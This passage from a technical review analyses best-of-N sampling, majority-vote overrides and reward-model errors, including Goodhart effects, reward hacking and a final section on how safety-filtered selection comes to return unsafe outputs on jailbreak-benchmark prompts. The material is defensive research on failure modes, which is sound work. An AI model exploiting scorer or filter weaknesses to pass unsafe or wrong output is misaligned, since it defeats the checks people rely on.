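Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss and returning nothing as zero, and they treated computation as free. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a large enough loss, the best limit was zero attempts.

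A program that passes the tests is less likely to be correct if earlier attempts failed, because tasks differ in difficulty. In a simplified model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of samples for them are correct. The rest are hard, and 13% of samples for them are correct. All correct programs pass the tests, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% for a program that passes after one failed attempt and 42% for one that passes after two. The share of passing programs that are correct is constant on any single task, but each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should therefore stop after two attempts.

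### Better tests and more judges

Stricter tests can still miss many errors. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written programs that had passed those tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a site that runs its own checks. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

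How thorough the tests need to be depends on which model wrote the code. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that wrong programs from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tended to fail almost any test, so a small random selection of tests filtered them out about as well as any other. This fits the low acceptance rate for Vicuna-7B's mistakes. Tests that are good enough for a small model may therefore be inadequate for its successor, so developers need to measure false acceptance again whenever they change the model.

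New programming tasks rarely come with tests, so a model may have to write them. Stroebl and colleagues left this case open and warned that such tests might also reject correct programs. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) trains one model to write both programs and tests, and judges the tests partly by how often they pass programs known to be flawed. The model improved at both over successive rounds of training, but it could misread a task and repeat the mistake in both the program and its test. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* reports that test suites built mainly from model-written data often miss the kinds of bugs people make.

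Another approach is to add a second checker. If two checkers each accept 1% of wrong samples and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of wrong samples pass both, which would raise the share of correct answers among accepted samples from 9% to 91% in the first example. Language models acting as judges don't come close to this. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to the MATH-500 problems. A judge chosen at random accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and a majority of nine such verdicts accepted 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

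More verdicts help only if they multiply the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, using nine verdicts instead of one multiplied the acceptance of correct answers by 1.03 and of wrong ones by 1.05, so the extra verdicts did not help. On GPQA's science questions, it multiplied the acceptance of correct answers by 1.07 and of wrong ones by 0.75, and accuracy with 64 samples per question rose by 4.8 percentage points.

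### Overriding a majority vote

For the many questions that have no tests, the system starts with a vote and then has to decide when to replace the winning answer with another. Ma and Zhang (2026) call this an override in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one and a regression if it does the reverse. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions.

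The study used 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions and three open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. On average, a vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was correct 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector could therefore have gained 9.3 percentage points. But when the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In most of these cases, none of the samples was correct, so a better selection method could not have helped without new answers to choose from.

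Ma and Zhang compared three sources of new answers. The same model could solve the problem again, it could write programs that computed the answer, or a different model, called the helper, could solve it. In each case they made eight attempts and overrode the vote only if at least five, six, seven or eight of them agreed on a different answer. The programs had to compute their result, for example by exhaustive search, and the researchers discarded any that only printed a number. For helpers, the table averages over three pairs of models:

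| Required agreement | Same model again | Programs | More accurate helper | Less accurate helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

(Changes in accuracy, in percentage points.)

The same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, its eight new attempts usually split among several answers. In 31% of these cases, at least five of the eight attempts repeated the original mistake.

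Programs did better. When at least five of the eight had to agree, they made 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. Requiring six removed all the regressions and left 2.6 rescues. When the vote was wrong, at least five programs agreed with it in only 11% of cases. Their main weakness was that many didn't produce a usable answer, which made unanimity hard to reach.

Running the programs seems to matter. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang compared executing a set of programs with asking the model to predict what they would print. Execution raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never led to an override. The evidence is limited, because all 15 overrides came from five questions.

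More accurate helpers produced the largest gains, but combining the models was little better than using the stronger one alone. R1-8B scored 69.6% by itself and 83.6% when five of eight samples from Qwen3-30B could override it. A plain vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B samples scored 84.0%. The best combination, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as its helper, scored about 86%, while a vote over 16 Qwen3-30B samples scored 84.2%, but this difference could be due to chance.

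Requiring more samples to agree made overrides rarer but not always more reliable. With more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of eight samples agreed, but only 54% were when all eight did. The unanimous overrides came from only five questions, which is too few to show that unanimity is worse. Their rarity does illustrate that a rule may cause few regressions simply because it seldom overrides an answer.

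### Training a model to combine answers

A system can replace the fixed rule with a model that reads all the solutions and writes a final one. Zhao and colleagues trained such an aggregator, AggLM, from Qwen3-1.7B. They took about 40,000 math problems with known answers, sampled 128 solutions to each from the original model and divided these into sets of eight. During training, the aggregator read a problem with one set of solutions, wrote its own solution and received a reward only if the final answer was correct.

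The choice of training sets mattered. The researchers called a set hard if its most common answer was wrong and easy if that answer was right. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones. The aggregator trained on this mixture scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME. Training on hard sets alone gave 46.1%, and including every available easy set gave 46.7%, both only slightly above the untrained model's 44.9%. According to the paper, hard sets alone give the model too few rewards to learn from, while too many easy sets give it little practice at recovering minority answers.

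The results for sets of eight solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning turned on, were:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Best-of-N, 72-billion-parameter scorer | 56.6% | 40.4% | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Aggregator before training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
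| Aggregator after training | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| At least one correct sample | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

The trained aggregator beat the vote on all four competitions, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, but the aggregator also beat the vote on all four when it was given solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B. Extra training on solving problems doesn't account for the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same problems directly, its single-sample score on the 2025 AIME rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%. Generating an aggregated answer takes roughly a third as many tokens as generating a new solution.

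The aggregator can return an answer that none of the samples contained. Given solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote without long reasoning, it scored 17.0% on HMMT 2024, although only 16.1% of the sets of solutions contained a correct answer. In one example, all eight solutions were wrong, and the aggregator combined parts of them to reach the correct answer, 510.

The aggregator's advantage over the vote was largest when the most common answer had few of the eight votes, and the two were about equal when it had many. This suggests that the aggregator recovers some minority answers. The gain could also come from new answers that the aggregator wrote, because Zhao and colleagues grouped the results by the leading answer's share of the votes, not by whether a correct answer had lost.

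In *PoTRE* (2026), a model reads the solutions of four agents and writes a final answer. When a correct answer had lost the vote, this step recovered it in 22% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher recovery from a narrower comparison. Its system finds the step where two lines of reasoning diverge and shows a trained auditor only the steps around it. The auditor is trained on pairs of correct and wrong branches with varying levels of support, so that it can't rely on popularity. It recovered 65% of outvoted correct answers on the GSM8K word problems and 82% on AMC, a mathematics competition.

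A rule that always picks the minority answer has a recovery rate of 100%, so a high recovery rate alone doesn't make a rule useful. The auditor also improved overall accuracy, beating voting by about 3.2 points on average. A general-purpose language-model judge in the same systems did slightly worse than voting in three of four cases.

### When a minority answer is worth accepting

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. On 686 questions, the debate ended with two models against one, and the lone model was right 175 times, or 25.5%. They compared several rules for deciding when to side with it:

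| Rule | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| A small classifier decides | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o's judgment helped distinguish correct minority answers from wrong ones. It sided with the minority in 40% of the cases where the minority was right and 18% of the cases where the minority was wrong, a ratio of 2.2. But the majority was right 2.9 times as often as the minority, so following a signal raises accuracy only if its ratio is above 2.9. The classifier's ratio was 12.7. It sided with far fewer correct minority answers than GPT-4o did, but it still raised accuracy because it rarely sided with wrong ones.

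The classifier is a set of decision trees that uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often the other models endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority had found an error in the majority's argument. GPT-4o supplied eight of these features, but the gain was still 1.4 points without them. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they reported results on, so the 1.7-point gain is probably an overestimate. With one threshold for all questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

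The classifier's flips were also more accurate on word problems, where all 11 were correct, than on commonsense questions, where three were correct and two were wrong. He and colleagues attribute the difference to arithmetic errors, which a lone model can point out clearly, while commonsense questions may have several plausible answers.

A model's confidence in its own answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each of its answers was true. Of the quarter of answers it rated highest, 32.1% were correct, compared with 35.4% of all its answers. In *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026), most attempts to correct a vote by having the same model review its solutions reduced accuracy.

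Cai and colleagues had more success by overriding the vote only when evidence from new attempts outweighed it. In one of their examples, a wrong answer led the correct one by 18 votes to 4. The model then solved the problem again after first stating what the question was asking, and 13 of these attempts gave the correct answer while 8 gave the wrong one. In further attempts, each starting from the interpretation behind one of the two answers, 4 gave the correct answer and none gave the wrong one. The rule adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, then multiplies the ratios of correct to wrong answers: 5/19 × 14/9 × 5/1 is about 2, which is above 1, so the correct answer wins. The full rule gives the new attempts less weight when many of them match neither answer. Across three models and three sets of mathematics problems, the rule overrode the vote 168 times, correcting 78 wrong answers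 and replacing 35 correct ones with wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

A minority answer is therefore worth accepting when the evidence for it is strong enough to overcome the odds against it. The evidence must be stronger still if a wrong flip does more harm than a correct one does good. If it did four times as much in the three-model debates, the required ratio would rise from 2.9 to 11.7, just below the classifier's 12.7. When only one sample in a thousand is correct, a checker must be about a thousand times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one before an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong. A proof checker can meet that requirement. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs, which limits their ratio to about 67. For GPT-4o's wrong programs, the limit is about 3.

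## Which scoring errors make more samples harmful?

Few tasks have a checker strict enough to pick out a rare correct answer, so many systems rely on a scorer instead. Every scorer makes mistakes, but only some kinds make the result worse as N grows. Gui and colleagues worked out which kinds, then looked for them in real scorers.

### What one more sample adds

Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at score quantile u. The integral that gave a class's selection probability earlier, with Q in place of q, gives the average quality of the output that best-of-N returns:

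V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du.

A new sample changes the result only if it outscores the best one so far. For any quantile u, the chance that the first N samples all fall below u and the next one lands above it is u^N(1 − u). The effect of one more sample is therefore the slope of Q, weighted by this chance:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) Q′(u) du.

The weight is never negative, so quality can fall only if Q slopes downward somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N+1), which is the 50th percentile when N goes from one to two, the 91st when it goes from 10 to 11, and the 99.9th when it goes from 1,000 to 1,001. At large N, quality therefore falls only if Q slopes downward near the top. A scorer that confuses bad answers with very bad ones may lower quality at small N, but not at large N.

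For the same reason, a scoring error in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until N is about 1/δ. In the earlier example, where one output in ten thousand is harmful and outscores everything else, that means N of about 10,000.

### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a score is true quality plus an error, where quality has upper and lower limits and the error doesn't depend on quality. Whether Q starts to fall then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

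Take answers that are either right, with a quality of 1, or wrong, with a quality of 0, and let 20% be right. To reach a score of s, a right answer needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong answer needs an error of s. If f is the probability density of the errors, then among answers with score s

odds of being right = ¼ × f(s − 1)/f(s).

The table applies this to three error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The heavy-tailed example is a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall off more slowly than any exponential.

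| Score | Right answers, normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 51% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% | 37% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 51% | 27% |

A wrong answer needs one more unit of error than a right answer to get the same score. With normally distributed errors, each extra unit is much less likely than the one before, so an answer with a high score is far more likely to be right than wrong. Accuracy therefore keeps rising toward 100% as more samples are drawn.

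With Laplace errors, each extra unit of size makes an error about 4.1 times less likely here, however large the error already is. A score of 10 is therefore no better evidence that an answer is correct than a score of 1. Best-of-N raises accuracy from 20% to about 51%, and further samples don't raise it any more.

With heavy-tailed errors, an extra unit of error makes less difference to likelihood as errors get larger. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. As more samples are drawn, accuracy rises at first and then falls back toward the 20% accuracy of a random sample. It doesn't fall below 20% because, when errors are independent of quality, a high score is never evidence against quality.

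The benefit of normal errors also arrives slowly. In this example, a sample scores above 5 about once in 150,000 draws with normal errors, but about once in 520 with heavy-tailed ones. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for a case in which half of all samples are right and the errors are large. With t-distributed errors it is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. (Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.)

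They also found that if the logarithm of the error density never curves upward, as with normal and Laplace errors, more samples never reduce average quality. For any other independent error, some mix of two quality levels makes Q fall somewhere.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

The heavy-tail result comes from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which examines the average quality of outputs that score above a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, this average returns to the average of all outputs. If the errors are light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit. "Catastrophic" here means only that the selection achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the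 tail of the error. It distinguishes a "weak" form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a "strong" form, in which it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues mainly studied training. When developers train a model to produce high-scoring outputs, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, to keep the outputs close to those on which the scorer is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any average score, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some model reaches that score while staying within that limit.

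For example, suppose the original model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, so only one in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model that gives such answers one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score about 1.5 higher. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013. If it instead gives answers that score above a million one time in a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is about 0.00003. True quality barely changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

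The theorem shows that such models exist but does not show that training will find them. The paper also proves that when errors are independent and light-tailed, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N depends only on N, so it gives two scorers the same value at the same N even if one keeps improving the result and the other brings it back to average.

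Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scores are heavy-tailed by having Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normal. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores, but the best they found was extremely improbable under the chat model. Using it for 1% of answers would raise the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35, which best-of-N reaches at about 1.7 million samples. These results are some evidence against heavy tails, but 16,000 texts are too few to show how the reward model scores one-in-a-million outputs.

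Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't make quality fall, yet quality did fall in Gao's experiment with an artificial judge. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on quality.

### When bad outputs have the most variable scores

In the earlier example, 20% of answers are right. If the scoring errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, right answers still score higher on average. But a score of 5 is four standard deviations above the average for right answers and only 3.3 above the average for wrong ones. About 36% of the answers that score 2 are right, compared with 3% of those that score 5. As N grows, accuracy approaches zero, so best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random.

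Gui and colleagues prove that, when scoring errors are normally distributed and one quality level has more variable errors than any other, the quality of the selected output approaches that level as the number of samples grows. More samples are therefore safe in the long run if the best outputs have the most variable errors, but best-of-N eventually returns the worst outputs if their errors vary most. This happens because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so at high enough scores a difference in spread outweighs any fixed difference in averages.

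A scorer can fail in this way even if its errors average zero at every quality level. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones, so the highest scores all go to middling outputs.

Dependence between quality and error isn't always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that average quality keeps rising with the score if quality and error follow a joint normal distribution and quality varies more than error, even when the two are correlated. This doesn't contradict the earlier example, because errors in a joint normal distribution have the same spread at every quality level. In the paper's other case, errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones are linked to the lowest quality. The average quality of the highest-scoring outputs then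 falls to its minimum.

Wrong answers often do have more variable scores in practice. Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, the right answers had the higher average score and the wrong answers the larger variance. If the scores are normal, this pattern means that accuracy first rises and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

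N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Yet average accuracy rose at every step from 32 to 8,192 samples with each of four scorers that the paper reports in detail. With one of these, an 8-billion-parameter scorer from the Skywork series, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. On the problems that the paper classes as reward hacking, accuracy with the same scorer fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Those problems were chosen because accuracy declined on them, so the result shows how severe a decline can be but not how common declines are.

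The predicted turning point can be far larger than any practical N. For the same scorer, on MATH answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, right answers had an average score of 8.3 and a variance of 7.1, while wrong answers had an average of 4.7 and a variance of 12. With these values, the formula gives a turning point of about 25,000 samples. Real scores also aren't normally distributed. On GSM8K answers by the same model, all six scorers gave wrong answers a long tail of very low scores. This tail increases the variance, but answers in it are never selected, so a large variance among wrong answers is only weak evidence that they will get the highest scores.

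### Simulated scores and a missing question

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated scores. They ran 162 settings with up to 512 samples each, combining three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality. In the main third of these settings, quality was spread evenly over a limited range. Normal errors never caused a decline in these settings, Laplace errors led to plateaus, and the four heaviest-tailed error distributions caused a decline at every level of correlation.

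A higher correlation delayed and reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, quality peaked at 12 samples when the correlation was 0.5 and at 32 when it was 0.95. By 512 samples, the loss was 0.50 standard deviations of quality at the lower correlation and 0.30 at the higher one.

In twelve further settings, the scorer's errors were normally distributed, with a spread that depended on output quality. When good outputs had the most variable errors, the selected output's quality was highest at 512 samples in all six settings. When bad outputs had the most variable errors, quality clearly declined in four of six settings, and in the worst case it ended below that of a random sample. In one of the declining settings, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which errors real scorers make.

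To test real scorers, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four reward models scored the same answers twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline for any scorer on either set as the number of samples grew. Without it, the only such decline was on MATH-500 with the Tulu-3 8B reward model, where accuracy peaked at four samples and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Removing the question changed that model's top-scoring 1% of answers from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate.

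It would be natural to conclude that the scorer failed because it couldn't see the question. But removing the question had also changed the format, because the answer now appeared as the user's message rather than as a reply to one. Gui and colleagues therefore ran two controls that kept the normal format:

| Input to the Tulu scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Loss by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
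| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Answer alone, as the user's message | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| A different question and answer | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 point, not significant |

Hiding the question caused no clear decline when the format was intact, so the changed format probably caused at least part of the failure. The high-scoring answers in the failed case were shorter than the others and contained fewer equations, which rules out a simple bias toward long answers. The experiment suggests that a scorer that works well can start to fail among the highest-scoring answers if it receives answers in an unfamiliar format.

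### Failures in code generation

The broadest test covers 13 reward models on five tasks, the 65 combinations mentioned earlier. The tasks are mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short programs. Four language models wrote 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task. Gui and colleagues' tail measure is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to each prompt minus the accuracy of all 32. A negative value means that the top-scoring eighth of answers is less accurate than average.

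The six combinations with a negative value all come from MBPP+, the programming task:

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail measure, in points | Best N | Loss by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
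| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

(The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are less certain than the others.)

The last four scorers ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. As expected, best-of-N with these scorers did worse than a single sample. This happened even with a large scorer, Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

The wrong programs with high scores looked polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the required function and include documentation. They were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions, which are lines that check the program's own results. These are correlations from a single set of programs judged by all six scorers, so they don't prove that polish caused the high scores. They fit the idea that a scorer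 reading code can judge its appearance more easily than its behavior.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the code. Eurus-7B's tail measure was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five scorers also did well with some models and badly with others. A test of a scorer therefore applies only to the language model that produced the test answers. All four models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

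### Can ordinary accuracy predict the trouble?

Gui and colleagues argued that average accuracy can hide a failure among the top scores. To test this, they split the prompts for each combination in half. They measured the scorer and chose the best N on one half, then checked whether that N beat 32 samples on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests. Using fewer samples clearly helped in nine, eight of them on the programming task.

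Each predictor was scored by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with the problem than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The tail measure, which was designed to predict this problem, had an AUC of 0.983. Ordinary accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, did about as well at 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

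This makes sense for these data because the failing scorers were poor at judging programs in general, and with 32 samples the top is a fairly wide band of scores. But the two measures can diverge: the simulated scorer ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and still made the result worse. At larger N, selection depends on a narrower band, which contributes less to average accuracy.

A third predictor, the spread of the highest scores, had an AUC of only 0.355. It uses no information about which answers are correct, so it is the same whether the highest-scoring answers are right or wrong. For the same reason, the roughly normal scores of Starling 7B-alpha are only limited evidence about whether more samples are harmful. Predicting a decline reliably requires answers whose true quality is known.

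### Beyond the largest N tested

Drawing more samples can do serious damage, as the 17-point loss with only 32 samples shows. But in 59 of the 65 combinations of task, model and scorer, the top-scoring samples were at least as accurate as average, and accuracy on mathematics often kept rising into the thousands of samples. These results support testing each combination and limiting N where the test finds a problem, rather than avoiding best-of-N everywhere.

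A curve that rises up to the largest tested N can still fall later. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any such N, there is another possible scorer whose results are almost identical up to that point but later return to the average of a random sample. This can happen even if nearly all errors are normally distributed and only a tiny share are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, because the heavy-tailed errors eventually produce all the highest scores. Making them ten times rarer only delays the decline until N is about ten times as large.

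In the simulations, for example, when errors followed a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, quality kept rising up to 512 samples at every level of correlation, although according to the theory it must eventually fall. A test with 32 samples per prompt can therefore support a system that draws up to 32, but a developer who wants to justify drawing 1,000 needs to test with at least that many.

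## Does a safety filter keep rare harmful outputs from being chosen?

Many systems draw N samples, remove those that a safety filter rejects, and return the highest-scoring sample that remains. The filter makes harmful candidates rarer, but some still pass, and the scorer ranks them alongside the safe ones. The scores of these harmful candidates determine whether the system returns them more or less often as N grows.

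### Contamination and amplification

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) analyze this pipeline in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They say safety hacking occurs when the system chooses an output that passed the filter but is unsafe. The term doesn't imply an attacker, because the prompt stays fixed and the system makes the choice. If the filter rejects every sample, the system returns nothing, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

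The paper separates two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the presence of unsafe samples among those that pass the filter. Amplification is the advantage the ranking gives these samples, so its baseline is a random choice among the accepted samples rather than the model's base rate.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, and a filter removes 90% of the unsafe outputs and no safe ones. About 0.1% of accepted samples are then unsafe, so choosing among them at random returns an unsafe one about 0.1% of the time, whatever N is. With 100 samples, best-of-N returns an unsafe one 9.5% of the time if the unsafe samples that pass the filter always score highest, and almost never if their scores are mediocre.

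### When an unsafe choice becomes nearly certain

Wachi and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the system returns an unsafe output. For any score t, let S be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let H be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. The system always returns an unsafe output if at least one accepted unsafe sample scores above t and no accepted safe sample does.

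The probability that no accepted safe sample scores above t is (1 − S)^N. This includes the cases in which no accepted unsafe sample does either, which have probability (1 − S − H)^N. Subtracting them gives

probability of an unsafe choice ≥ (1 − S)^N − (1 − S − H)^N.

The bound holds for every t and is tightest at the t that makes the right-hand side largest. For example, suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe sample. With t at the highest safe score, S is zero and H is 1%, so the bound equals the exposure, which is 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

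N × S is the expected number of accepted safe samples that score above a threshold, and N × H is the expected number of accepted unsafe ones. If some threshold, which may rise with N, makes N × S approach zero while N × H grows without limit, the probability of choosing an unsafe output approaches 100% as N grows. This can happen even when unsafe samples are a tiny minority of those that pass the filter, as long as they dominate the very highest scores. It is the upper-tail problem from the previous section, now among filtered samples. If only some prompts meet the condition, the average rate over all prompts eventually reaches at least the share of prompts that do.

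Small average errors don't rule this out. Wachi and colleagues show why with a model that has only two outputs, a safe one with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The filter correctly gives the safe output a safety score of 1. It should give the unsafe output 0 but gives it b, which is just enough to pass. Both outputs have a true quality of zero, but the scorer rates the unsafe one slightly higher, by an amount ξ. Best-of-N then returns the unsafe output whenever it is among the samples, which has probability

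1 − (1 − ε)^N.

Average error, measured in the usual way as the square root of the mean squared error, is b√ε for the filter and ξ√ε for the scorer, so both shrink toward zero as ε does. If ε is one in ten thousand and b is 0.95, the filter's average error is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scorer's error can be smaller still, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. With 10,000 samples, the system still returns the unsafe output 63% of the time.

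### A rare class that takes over

A simulation in the same paper shows the process with less extreme assumptions. Each sample belongs to one of three classes:

| Class | Base rate | True quality | Standard deviation of scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the filter | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes the filter | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected by the filter | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The scoring errors are normally distributed with mean zero, so the scorer correctly rates safe outputs higher on average. But its ratings of unsafe outputs vary five times as much as its ratings of safe ones.

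Wachi and colleagues ran 5,000 trials at each N and left out those in which nothing passed the filter. Unsafe outputs made up 2.3% of choices with one sample and 99.96% with 8,192, while the average true quality of the chosen output fell from 0.79 to 0.20. (The exact figure for one sample is 2.5%, because unsafe outputs are 1% of all samples and 40% of samples pass.)

The lower bound explains the result. A safe output needs an error of five standard deviations to score above 1.8, and only about one sample in nine million is a safe output that scores this high. An unsafe output needs an error of 1.6 standard deviations, and about one sample in 1,800 is an unsafe output above 1.8. A set of 8,192 samples therefore contains an average of 4.5 unsafe outputs above 1.8 and almost never contains a safe one. At this threshold, the lower bound is 98.8%.

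A test with few samples would miss the danger. Calculated directly from the three distributions, the rate of unsafe choices is 2.3% with ten samples, slightly lower than with one, but it rises to 14% with a hundred and 69% with a thousand. In small sets, a safe output is usually chosen because safe outputs score higher on average.

When Wachi and colleagues gave the scorer's errors the same spread for unsafe outputs as for safe ones, unsafe choices disappeared by N = 32. When the spread for unsafe outputs was 0.6, 69.7% of choices were unsafe at N = 8,192. Choosing at random among accepted samples kept the unsafe rate near its starting level throughout. More samples are therefore dangerous here only when the scorer sometimes greatly overrates unsafe outputs that the filter missed.

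### The same samples under two scorers

To see whether real models behave this way, Wachi and colleagues took prompts from HarmBench, AdvBench and *JailbreakBench* (2024), three benchmarks for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. After removing duplicates, they used 714 prompts for the test and 179 for calibration. They drew 256 answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at a temperature of 1, for a total of 228,608 answers.

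The filter was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. An answer passed if Llama Guard estimated at least a 95% probability that it was safe. The main scorer was Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used HarmBench's own classifier to determine which accepted answers were really unsafe and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of each prompt's answers.

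They then repeated the selection with a different reward model, Skywork, using the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. In another test, they went back to Beaver but replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter filter from Google, set to accept about the same share of answers.

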